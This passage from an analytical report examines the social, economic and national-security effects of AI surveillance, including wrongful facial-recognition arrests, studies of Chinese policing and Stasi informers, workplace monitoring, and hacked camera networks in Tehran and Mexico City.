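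Most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States came from a different use of facial recognition, in which detectives search a large collection of photographs for faces similar to one in a picture from a crime scene. The larger the collection, the more likely it is to contain an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit. A false match leads to a wrongful arrest when detectives treat the resemblance as proof and don't check where the person was at the time of the crime.

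Mondaq describes several wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after false matches. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent six months in jail because software had matched her to a bank fraud suspect 1,200 miles away. Nearly all the documented cases involved Black people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that some algorithms misidentified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as those of White men. The best algorithms have since narrowed that gap, but many police forces don't use them.

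Williams settled his case with Detroit in 2024, and the city's police can no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone. Their face recognition searches for violent crime suspects had already fallen to 28 that year, and later fell to nine, 91% fewer than in 2023. The department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions its searches produced, so the number of useful leads it gave up is unknown.

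### How the threshold changes the errors

Police who raise the threshold for a facial recognition match flag fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off for software from the company Corsight. The laboratory used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

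The researchers used such a long list because errors on a realistic one would have been too rare to study. They then scaled the results down, on the assumption that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

FPIR is the share of people not on the list who trigger an alert. N is the number of faces on the list, c is how many times longer the new list is, and T is the threshold.

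| Threshold | False alerts with a list of 18,000 | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | more than 1 in 1,000 for the worst-affected group | statistically significant |
| 55 | about 1 in 5,700 overall | not significant |
| 61 and above | none | none |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software found 89% of the people it should have found. It did best with Black men (94%) and worst with White men (86%), but this difference could be due to chance. The laboratory judged the software equitable at 55 but not at 50. However, its judgement about false alerts at 55 relies on only three misidentified volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man). With so few errors, the test could easily have missed a real difference between groups.

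The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests in its guidance that false alerts be kept below 1 in 1,000. That limit is loose for a crowd: at the Notting Hill Carnival, it would have allowed about 290 false alerts, more than the number of correct ones. A rate of 1 in 5,700 would have produced about 50 false alerts.

Longer watch lists also produce more false alerts. If police made their lists ten times longer and kept the same threshold, they would get about ten times as many false alerts. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for British police, wants a national watch list of the most serious offenders (LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*). He says he wants the lists to stay targeted, with names from Manchester added when a Manchester football team plays in London.

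### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Police can use the same alerts to find people who have joined a protest. The most thorough study of how facial recognition affects unrest is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It examined whether Chinese police buy the technology because of unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

They took 9,267 local events from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. The events were protests, public demands, and threats such as calls for a boycott. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surroundings, in each quarter of the year:

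purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The regression controls for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest.

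The link might still not have been causal, since a booming city may have both more labour disputes and more money for police technology. The researchers therefore looked for unrest that happened partly because of the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may keep residents of one city at home while a dry evening brings out residents of another. The weather has no obvious connection with the police budget, so if purchases rise after unrest of this kind, the unrest is probably the cause.

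The researchers started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and a marker for unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure, to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, which left them less room to choose convenient ones. The most useful predictor combined thunder with unrest elsewhere. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimate of β rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

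Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers therefore asked whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology:

unrest = β1 × AI + β2 × weather + β3 × (weather × AI) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

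"AI" is the amount of facial recognition technology that police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from weather conditions. The estimates were 0.92 for β2 and −0.23 for β3. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in "weather" therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more of the technology than average, the same rise increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

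Facial recognition and cameras together cut the effect of the weather on unrest by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, which suggests that the software made the difference. Unrest also did not respond significantly less to the weather where banks, hospitals and schools had bought facial recognition, which makes it less likely that the police purchases were just a sign of a modern, well-run city.

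Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition in each prefecture was a choice, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have cracked down in other ways that the study did not capture. The result held, however, when the researchers controlled for past police hiring. The basic estimate of β3 narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, but it was significant when the controls included population. The estimate of β1 was close to zero, so in average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had about as much unrest as others. The technology seems to have reduced unrest only when conditions made it more likely.

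The study cannot show why people stayed at home. The police may have detained organisers, or people may have feared the cameras would recognise them. Olvera (2024) suggests in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* that agencies' exaggerated claims could be part of the reason, as in the panopticon bluff.

Beraja and colleagues also found that the police purchases helped the companies that sold the technology. Two years after a company's first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They see a cycle in which repression funds better AI, which then makes repression easier. They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that the cycle has to continue.

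### People punished after identification

Global Voices presents two recent punishments for small acts of protest in Russia as examples of AI surveillance, but it does not show that software recognised either person. In February 2026 a 15-year-old girl in Stavropol, in southern Russia, wrote "Navalny" on a bus stop, two years after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in prison. In June a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour. A pensioner in Astrakhan got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Global Voices says that the authorities identified the pensioner from surveillance footage, but an officer could have done that by watching the recording.

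The role of AI is clearer in some older cases. Nikolai Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro in 2019 with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police found and arrested him within days. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that the police had used facial recognition and that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. In 2021 police came to Yevgeny Yesenov's home the day after he attended a rally, and he received a four-year sentence. Global Voices calls his case the first in Russia in which analysis of surveillance video led to arrests.

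Being in a crowd once gave people some protection, because police could not arrest everyone on the spot and had no practical way to identify the rest later. Recorded footage removes much of that protection. A government can let a rally finish peacefully in front of foreign journalists and arrest participants the following week.

### Could AI make repressive rule last?

Repressive rulers have always needed many helpers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and more than 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Any of them could warn a target, write a lazy report or refuse an order. On 9 October that year, security forces in Leipzig stood by while about 70,000 people marched against the government, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

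If software did most of the surveillance, a ruler would need fewer helpers, so fewer people could refuse to take part. Suppose a secret operation needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, the chance falls to about 10%. Martin Beraja told Olvera that these systems also give poor autocracies the deterrent effect of a patrol without the expense, and that such governments "may end up looking less violent" because the systems prevent unrest.

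This argument can be extended to suggest that repressive rule could be permanent. If opponents cannot meet unobserved, they cannot build a movement large enough to make soldiers hesitate. A dictator's successor could also use the software just as easily, so the government might survive its founder's death, when many such governments are weak.

The Chinese data support one step of this argument. Police departments that bought more facial recognition hired fewer people a year later. But a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs, so the departments still needed people, though with different skills, and they still needed officers to make arrests and clear crowds from squares.

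**Elite splits.** Most dictators have more to fear from members of their own regime than from popular uprisings. By the political scientist Milan Svolik's count, coups removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while uprisings removed about a tenth. If AI had prevented all those uprisings and changed nothing else, about nine in ten of these dictators would still have lost power. Sania and colleagues likewise describe research on how autocrats must satisfy a ruling elite while repressing everyone else.

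A ruler could use AI surveillance software to monitor the elite, including by reading generals' messages. This might prevent some coups but provoke others, since a general who learns that the ruler suspects him has little to lose by attempting one. Coups often replace one dictator with another, so the population often gains little from them.

People who expect punishment for criticism hide what they think. A model trained on their posts will reflect what frightened people are willing to say, so a ruler may see loyalty everywhere until a crisis. False reports from officials add to the problem, and better AI cannot recover opinions that people never expressed. This weakness matters less for identification, because facial recognition can identify someone at a rally even if the government doesn't understand why people are angry.

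People learn what a surveillance system can detect and change their behaviour. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. The government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions within weeks, though police also traced many of the participants. China's surveillance system, the most extensive in the world, did not prevent the protests or keep the government from giving way to them. But someone who leaves their phone at home to avoid being tracked is also harder to invite to the next meeting, so adaptation may protect individuals better than it protects movements.

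**Dependence on the operators.** A ruler who replaces informants with software comes to depend on the people who run it. An informant who changes sides can protect one street, but a system administrator could delete a name from every watch list in the country, warn the whole opposition or switch the system off during a coup. A second system to watch the administrators would also need people to run it. If AI agents did the work, the ruler would depend on whoever trained and updated them.

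A ruler who relies on AI surveillance may find it easier to pay, flatter and guard a few hundred engineers than to keep 90,000 officers loyal. The engineers would be unlikely to side with protesters, because they would be well paid and could be held responsible for their work if the government fell. They could still side with a rival within the government, who would take over the cameras, watch lists and staff in working order.

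## Economic effects

Companies earn money by building surveillance systems, and the people under surveillance can lose money as a result. Researchers have measured the companies' gains mainly in China and the losses mainly in the former East Germany.

### What police data are worth to a company

A police contract can give a facial-recognition company data as well as money. Companies train their software on many images of the same people from different angles, and street cameras supply these in quantities that private companies can rarely collect themselves. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company with such a contract can reuse the images, or the algorithm it trained on them, in a product for shops that want to track their customers.

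Working for the police could also hold a company back by occupying engineers who would otherwise write commercial software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested which effect was stronger. It identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, about 1,100 of which had won a government contract, and counted each company's new products in the official software register.

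The researchers compared companies whose first police contracts gave them access to different amounts of data. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median when the police awarded it, and data-scarce if it had fewer. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each half-year before and after the contract:

commercial products = β1 × data-rich + β2 + company effect + period effect + error

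β2 measures how a company's output changed around a data-scarce contract, and β1 measures the additional change around a data-rich one. Every company in this comparison had won a police contract, so the prestige and money that such contracts bring should largely cancel out.

After three years, the companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.9), or 20.2% of their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government customers, or 51.9%. Police work therefore did not crowd out commercial work. But the other companies had also increased their commercial output, by 5.8 products, after their contracts, so the extra data accounted for only about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

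Companies that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, which might have helped them grow anyway. However, their output had not been rising faster before the contract. The result also held when the study accounted for these differences and when it left out contracts in a company's home province, where political connections would help most. A more serious limitation is that the study counted products, not sales or profits. It also used a model to sort the products by type of customer, and the model's median accuracy was only 72%.

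The Chinese economy may gain less than these companies do. Beraja and colleagues note that giving data to selected companies can discourage new ones from entering the market.

### The home-market advantage

Economists call it a *home-market effect* when strong domestic demand helps a country export a product. Companies recover much of their development cost at home and improve the product before they sell it abroad. The police are a large part of the home market for Chinese surveillance companies. Beraja and colleagues report that these companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts. A foreign interior ministry that buys from them gets software already trained on Chinese street footage.

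Police data probably explain only part of China's export lead. The same trade data show a moderate Chinese advantage in steam turbines and laser equipment, which don't depend on footage from street cameras, so subsidies and manufacturing strength probably matter too. China's advantage should also be weaker for language models, which learn mostly from text that companies in any country can collect.

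Exports can give the exporting company more data. In 2018 Zimbabwe reportedly agreed to let the Chinese company CloudWalk use images of its citizens to improve its recognition of African faces. If such data are as valuable as the Chinese results suggest, a government that provides them should at least demand a lower price.

### What informers cost East Germans

The Stasi's informers were ordinary people who secretly reported on their friends, colleagues and neighbours. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studied how this spying affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. In the 1980s, active informers made up between 0.12% and 1.03% of each county's population.

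A simple comparison of counties is misleading. People from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, perhaps because the Stasi recruited more heavily where people were sociable and the economy was promising.

The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made almost all policy, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory. Neighbouring counties could therefore be alike in most ways and still have different numbers of informers. In simplified form, the equation was:

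outcome = β × informer share + county-pair effect + controls + error

A county might still have had more informers because of local conditions, such as unrest at a factory. To remove such influences, the researchers used only the part of each county's informer share that they could predict from the average in the rest of its district. They took outcomes from a survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990, and assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

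The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more informers, which is about one extra informer for every 700 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
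| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the loss of income is about 2% to 9%. The result for self-employment is less certain because it narrowly failed two stricter statistical tests.

The timing suggests that distrust contributed to the loss of income. People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics immediately after reunification, but their incomes fell behind only in the mid-1990s. Lower education could explain about half of the lost income. The Stasi had kept some people out of university, but the effect on education was, if anything, larger among people young enough to study after 1990. Lichter and colleagues suggest that people who trust others less also invest less in their own education.

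The evidence on migration is inconsistent. The 2016 version of *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* reported that more people left heavily watched areas in the 1990s and 2000s. The 2019 version found no significant effect on whether people left their home county.

The researchers also calculate that Stasi surveillance could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This figure is much more speculative than their other results because it requires an estimate of what people would have earned in a county with no informers, and every county they observed had some.

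### From informers to software

Automated surveillance may harm trust between friends less than informants do, because it doesn't rely on friends betraying each other. Lichter and colleagues expect this difference to matter, but think electronic surveillance could still reduce trust in institutions. After Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's programmes in 2013, many people told pollsters that they had changed how they used phones and the internet. Spyware may also damage friendships, since one infected phone can expose everyone in a group chat.

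Surveillance can erode trust only if people know or suspect it exists, so a secret system might do little economic harm until someone exposes it. But a ruler who wants to deter protest has to let people know the state is watching, and so risks the same withdrawal from public life that followed Stasi surveillance.

The harm from punishment applies more directly to AI surveillance. People lost university places and promotions because of their Stasi files, and a government could use a model's flags in the same way against far more people, many of them flagged by mistake.

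Software reduces the amount of labour that surveillance takes from other work. The Stasi's full-time staff could have done something more useful. A state that replaces most of its watchers with software frees much of that labour, even if the damage to trust remains.

### Debt and dependence on one vendor

A road or a port may bring in money to repay the loan that paid for it, but a camera network brings in little besides fines. If the loan is in dollars, the government also takes on currency risk. If the local currency loses 30% of its value against the dollar, each repayment costs 43% more in local money.

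Surveillance purchases are usually too small to cause a debt crisis. When Zambia defaulted in 2020, it owed more than $10 billion abroad. The roughly $350 million it reportedly spent on Chinese safe-city programmes would have been only a few percent of that debt. A more realistic concern is that the government could have spent the money on other things, such as detectives, street lights or clinics.

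Dependence on one vendor can raise prices long after the original sale. Suppose a city pays its vendor $10 million a year for maintenance, and a rival offers to do the work for $6 million. Switching would save $20 million over five years, but if the rival's software does not work with the installed equipment, the city would also have to spend $30 million replacing it. The city will stay, and the vendor could charge almost $12 million a year before switching became worthwhile.

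Replacing equipment can be expensive. The US Federal Communications Commission estimated that removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks, mostly small and rural ones, would cost about $5 billion. Camera buyers can limit replacement costs by requiring ONVIF, an industry standard that lets equipment from different makers work together. It is harder to transfer years of stored footage and watch lists to a new system and retrain staff to use it.

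### Surveillance at work

Employers also buy surveillance tools, usually to get more work out of their staff. Scientific American reports that the market for employee monitoring should exceed $4 billion in 2026. According to California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), two in three American workers are monitored electronically. Much of this monitoring counts keystrokes, parcels and the like, but language models can also read what workers write, and do so very cheaply.

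The best recent experiment found that surveillance had no significant effect on productivity on average. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, studied 434 remote workers on Upwork, an online labour market. They sorted the workers by their earlier productivity, then randomly chose which to put under surveillance and which to tell that the decision reflected their performance. Workers who got no explanation produced less, whether the employer was introducing surveillance or removing it. Lyons told UC San Diego that the money companies spend on these tools "may not have been money well spent".

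Short online jobs differ from warehouse work, but other research suggests the same conclusion. A 2025 review by König, described in Scientific American, found little sign that electronic surveillance of employees improves their performance. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a German bakery chain removed two unpopular monitoring checklists from a random half of its shops. Sales rose in those shops and fewer managers left, with no measurable increase in problems. The checklists involved no AI, but the experiment shows that the time workers spend on being monitored can reduce sales.

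Surveys suggest larger harms, but they are weaker evidence. In ADP Research's *People at Work 2025* (2025), workers who said their employers watched them were nearly three times less likely to report high productivity and more than three times as likely to report negative stress every day. Employers may watch struggling workers more closely, and stressed workers may be quicker to notice surveillance, so monitoring may not have caused either difference.

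The California Labor Lab reports that research consistently links electronic monitoring to stress, anxiety and depression. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) describes investigations that found electronic quotas can make workers speed up and raise their risk of injury. But People Matters cites a US Government Accountability Office report that found monitoring can also give early warning of health problems and improve safety in hazardous places.

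If monitoring rarely raises output, employers may still gain from it by paying less. In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued that employers who cannot easily see who is slacking pay more than they otherwise would, so that workers fear losing their jobs. In a simplified version of their model, a worker has reason to work hard if:

q × P ≥ e

The threat of dismissal deters a worker from slacking when the expected loss from getting caught is at least as large as the gain from slacking. If the worker gains $200 by slacking and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the job has to be worth at least $2,000 more to the worker than the alternative. If monitoring software raises that chance to 50%, $400 is enough. The employer gets the same work for less pay, and the worker has less bargaining power. Researchers would need data on pay as well as output to find out how often this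 happens.

Employers can also use monitoring to predict which workers will organise. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, scored its shops by their risk of unionising, using data such as staff turnover and racial diversity. This is similar to an interior ministry ranking districts by their risk of protest.

### The commercial cost of restraint

A developer that refuses surveillance work loses a contract, and a less careful rival may gain it. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and one turns down a $500 million contract that the other accepts. The rival then earns 5% more and can spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers. To make up the loss, the careful developer must win other business of similar size and profit. A refusal can also cost a developer more than the contract, as it did when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence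 work.

A rival that wins the contract may also get data, as the Chinese facial-recognition companies did. This data advantage matters less for hosted language models if the government forbids the developer to train on its files.

Restrictions can help a company attract staff, or at least keep them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract and published the principles that included its pledge on surveillance. Employees seem to have less influence now. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, and it dropped the pledge the following year.

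Some customers also avoid companies they associate with surveillance. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American phone company Verizon, partly because of concerns about the NSA. A developer with a strict usage policy might win customers like this, but the Verizon case does not show how much business such a policy would bring in. Foreign governments may care more about which country's laws bind a supplier than about its usage policy.

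If a law binds every supplier in a country, a developer that refuses a sale does not lose it to a domestic competitor. Developers cannot easily achieve the same result by agreement, because competition law may treat a joint refusal to serve a customer as an illegal boycott.

Companies that sell many other products can most easily afford to stop selling surveillance technology. In 2020, during protests against police violence in the United States, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police. All three had much larger sources of revenue. Clearview AI, which sells mainly to the police, kept selling. As diversified companies withdraw, more of the business goes to specialists that cannot afford to turn it down.

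## National security effects

A camera network that a government installs to watch its citizens may also help its enemies track its officials, because the footage is useful to anyone who can see it, including foreign spies and drug cartels.

### The cartel and the FBI

In 2018 the FBI was working on the case against the Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán when someone connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location. According to the FBI, the hacker also followed the official through the city's camera system and identified the people the official met. The agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential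 sources and witnesses.

This account comes from *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The public version doesn't make clear whether the hacker broke into the phone or got the records elsewhere. Reuters originally used "hacked phones" in the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), then changed it to "used phone data".

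The audit concerns what the FBI calls *ubiquitous technical surveillance*, the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The data come from cameras, phones, payments, travel bookings and online activity. The audit describes a crime family head who suspected an employee of informing and searched the employee's call logs for numbers linked to law enforcement. It also cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who could identify 90% of cardholders in anonymised data from four transactions each.

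The audit does not report that the cartel or the crime family used AI. AI would mainly change the scale of such work. The cartel's hacker followed one official, but someone with face-matching software could try to follow everyone who left the embassy. The inspector general concluded that commercial technology had made it easier than ever for less sophisticated states and criminals to exploit such data. But the inspector general's office blacked out many of its examples, so outsiders cannot judge how often this happens.

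Some FBI and CIA officials called the threat "existential", but the FBI was slow to deal with it. In 2023 it asked a team of senior executives to identify its weaknesses. The only written analysis the auditors received was one page of general questions, such as whether existing policies were sufficient. The FBI later said that the page was only an outline. Its counterintelligence division had already produced a much more detailed study. A police force with its first command centre will probably find the threat harder to deal with than the FBI has.

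### Captured camera networks

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. On 28 February 2026, Israel used some of them to track down Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and then killed him in an air strike. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) cites an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. The latter said that Israel had hacked almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and sent the data to its own servers. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped to work out where those people lived, which routes they took to work and who protected them.

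The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* summarises a similar account in the Financial Times, and a senior Israeli defence official confirmed the hacking to Michigan Public (2026). All these sources are anonymous, and Israel benefits if its enemies believe it can see everything. But an Iranian politician had warned five months earlier that all the cameras at the country's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". The cameras were only part of the operation. A former Israeli security officer told Kang and Mednick that such strikes also rely on undercover agents and bugged conversations, and that cameras help to confirm the target's identity.

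AI lets an intruder search far more stolen footage than people could watch. A network of 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day, which would take 30,000 eight-hour shifts to watch one screen at a time. Software can search it for a face or a car almost immediately. The intruder may not need such software. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that some cameras now analyse images themselves and send digital representations of faces with the video. Anyone who broke into a system built to recognise dissidents could receive those data too.

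Other forces have used their enemies' cameras. Israeli media reported that Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel to monitor army patrols before its attack on 7 October 2023. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, found that hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry accessed live camera feeds from Jerusalem on 17 June 2025. Iran attacked the city with missiles six days later, and Israeli authorities said that day that Iran was exploiting hacked cameras. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the footage made the missiles more accurate. Bloomberg's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) quotes a former Israeli official who thought the Iranians wanted to see where earlier missiles had landed. More than 20 agencies also warned in 2025 that Russian state hackers were targeting cameras at logistics and technology companies, according to ASIS International.

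Large networks are hard to defend because an intruder needs only one way in. If each camera in a network of 10,000 independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance per camera is 1 in 1,000, the result is over 99.99%. In practice, thousands of cameras may run the same software, so their flaws are not independent and a single mistake can expose them all.

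Cutting a camera network off from the internet makes it harder to hack, but an insider can still give an attacker access. After Khamenei's death, Russia temporarily shut down the camera system that protects President Putin and isolated it from the internet before turning it back on, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kyiv Post. That system is separate from Moscow's nearly 300,000 city cameras, which would be much harder to switch off. Sanctions make it harder for Iran to secure its networks, which often rely on older equipment and pirated software.

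### What suppliers can see

A vendor that maintains a surveillance system often has access to it. In 2021 hackers found the login details for an administrator account at Verkada, an American camera company. The account gave them access to live video from about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals and jails. The case shows that a supplier can keep extensive access to its customers' cameras, although the hackers who used that access were outsiders, not a foreign government.

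Cheaper cameras can have similar weaknesses. In 2019 the security researcher Paul Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of devices made by a few Chinese manufacturers and sold under dozens of brand names. Scientific American reports that some vendors route one customer's video through another customer's camera, where anyone monitoring the traffic could intercept it. Marrapese's work shows that spying through these cameras is possible, but not that a manufacturer has done it.

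Governments have used suppliers of other products for espionage and sabotage. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, at first jointly with West German intelligence. It rigged the machines so that it could read the messages of governments that bought them. In 2024 Israel used shell companies to sell the Lebanese group Hezbollah pagers that contained explosives. American, German and Israeli agencies carried out these operations, so avoiding Chinese equipment does not remove the risk.

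The evidence about Chinese suppliers is more disputed. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. In 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had stolen footage from the building's cameras, but hackers would not have needed a supplier's help. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. This is a good reason to keep Chinese companies away from sensitive buildings, but it does not prove that any of them has used a maintenance contract to spy on a foreign city.

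A supplier may also have access to data because the customer agreed to it, as Zimbabwe reportedly did when it let CloudWalk use images of its citizens. A supplier can put pressure on a government without looking at any footage. If its police depended on a command centre that only one foreign company could repair, that company's government could threaten to delay repairs during a dispute.

### Pursuing critics abroad

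*Transnational repression* is a government's use of threats, surveillance or violence to silence critics who live outside its borders. It can threaten the host country as well as the exile, because a foreign state is in effect policing people on the host country's territory. In a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Efstathiou (2026) calls transnational repression "a serious threat to national security".

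AI makes it cheaper for a government to find and follow critics abroad. The profiling and unmasking methods that Chen, Lermen and their colleagues tested need only public web pages, so they work across borders. At less than $3 a profile, an agency could profile 20,000 exiles for less than $60,000. A language model can also translate what exiles write in a host country's language and draft threats in a language that no officer speaks. AI helps less with threatening an exile's relatives at home, one of the most effective methods, because the government usually knows who the relatives are and already has police who can visit them.

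The best evidence of AI in such work comes from the Chinese unit that OpenAI exposed for its campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI estimates that China's wider effort involves at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Taiwan News reports that operators once posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law. The operators also forged American county court documents to get social media posts removed, but never fully carried out the plan. Neither tactic requires AI, and the size of the staff suggests that AI was helping people rather than replacing them.

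Elsewhere the evidence is thin. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) describe *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* as exploratory. They mix real and hypothetical cases and say they lack examples of AI for some topics. They cite a contract worth about $148,000 for facial recognition in Istanbul when discussing how Turkey helps China pursue Uyghurs. But their source is an article about Turkey's crackdown on its own protesters, so the contract is weak evidence of help for China.

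Harrison and Wisniak's *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026) describes a deepfake video that state-linked actors reportedly circulated in 2025 to discredit Rushan Abbas, who runs a Uyghur advocacy group in the United States. The article also describes an Egyptian system that scans social media for 26 kinds of content, including calls for protests. That description closely matches a tender that leaked from Egypt's interior ministry in 2014, long before today's language models. The article says only that the system is likely to affect Egyptians abroad.

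Exiles have reasons not to report harassment, and outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI model or a human officer wrote a threatening message. The known cases may therefore be a small part of the total, but this possibility is not evidence that AI has made repression of exiles more common.

Host governments can punish such repression by expelling diplomats or prosecuting agents, but are sometimes reluctant to do so. Citizen Lab's *New EU Report Urges More Aggressive Action Against Transnational Repression* (2026) describes research that found European countries respond more weakly when China is responsible. Emile Dirks, one of the researchers, thinks economic ties are the likely reason.

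### The case for building these tools at home

Intelligence agencies in democracies argue that they need the same capabilities to detect attacks and keep pace with rivals. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large datasets. According to Privacy International, they were also training AI to test whether their own operations could stay secret. The FBI could use AI this way to check whether a cartel could identify an informant from camera footage and phone records. The Justice Department's inspector general urged the FBI to use the new opportunities to gather intelligence as well as to defend itself.

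This argument is strong for tools that target foreign armies and spies. A country that cannot analyse a rival's camera footage may also fail to notice what its own cameras reveal. But needing these tools does not mean that a country needs bulk data about its own population. In 2014 an independent American oversight board judged an NSA programme that targeted foreigners abroad to be valuable, but it found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. AI could find patterns in phone records that analysts missed in 2014, though searches would still produce many false alarms because the targets are rare.

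Critics reply that a government which builds these tools at home creates a target for its enemies. Security expert Schneier's *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel* concludes from the Mexico City case that whoever builds a surveillance system cannot control who uses it. A better example of the danger to a wealthy democracy came in 2024, when American officials said Chinese hackers had broken into US phone companies. The hackers copied some of the information the companies had collected for law enforcement under court orders, and China could have learned from it whom the FBI was watching.

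The government that builds the tools may also abuse them. A court opinion released in 2023 found that the FBI had improperly searched foreign intelligence data for information about 133 people arrested during the American protests of 2020. In 2025 the Trump administration reportedly began using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those it thought supported Hamas. The government was also judging people by their political speech, though its defenders could call this counter-terrorism. Outside controls are weak in Britain too, where Privacy International found that intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules on AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether a supplier should set limits where outside controls are weak.

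A hacker or a future president can do less harm to citizens with an agency's AI model if the agency keeps little data about its own country's people. A model that searches captured foreign documents, for example, gives either one little power over citizens.
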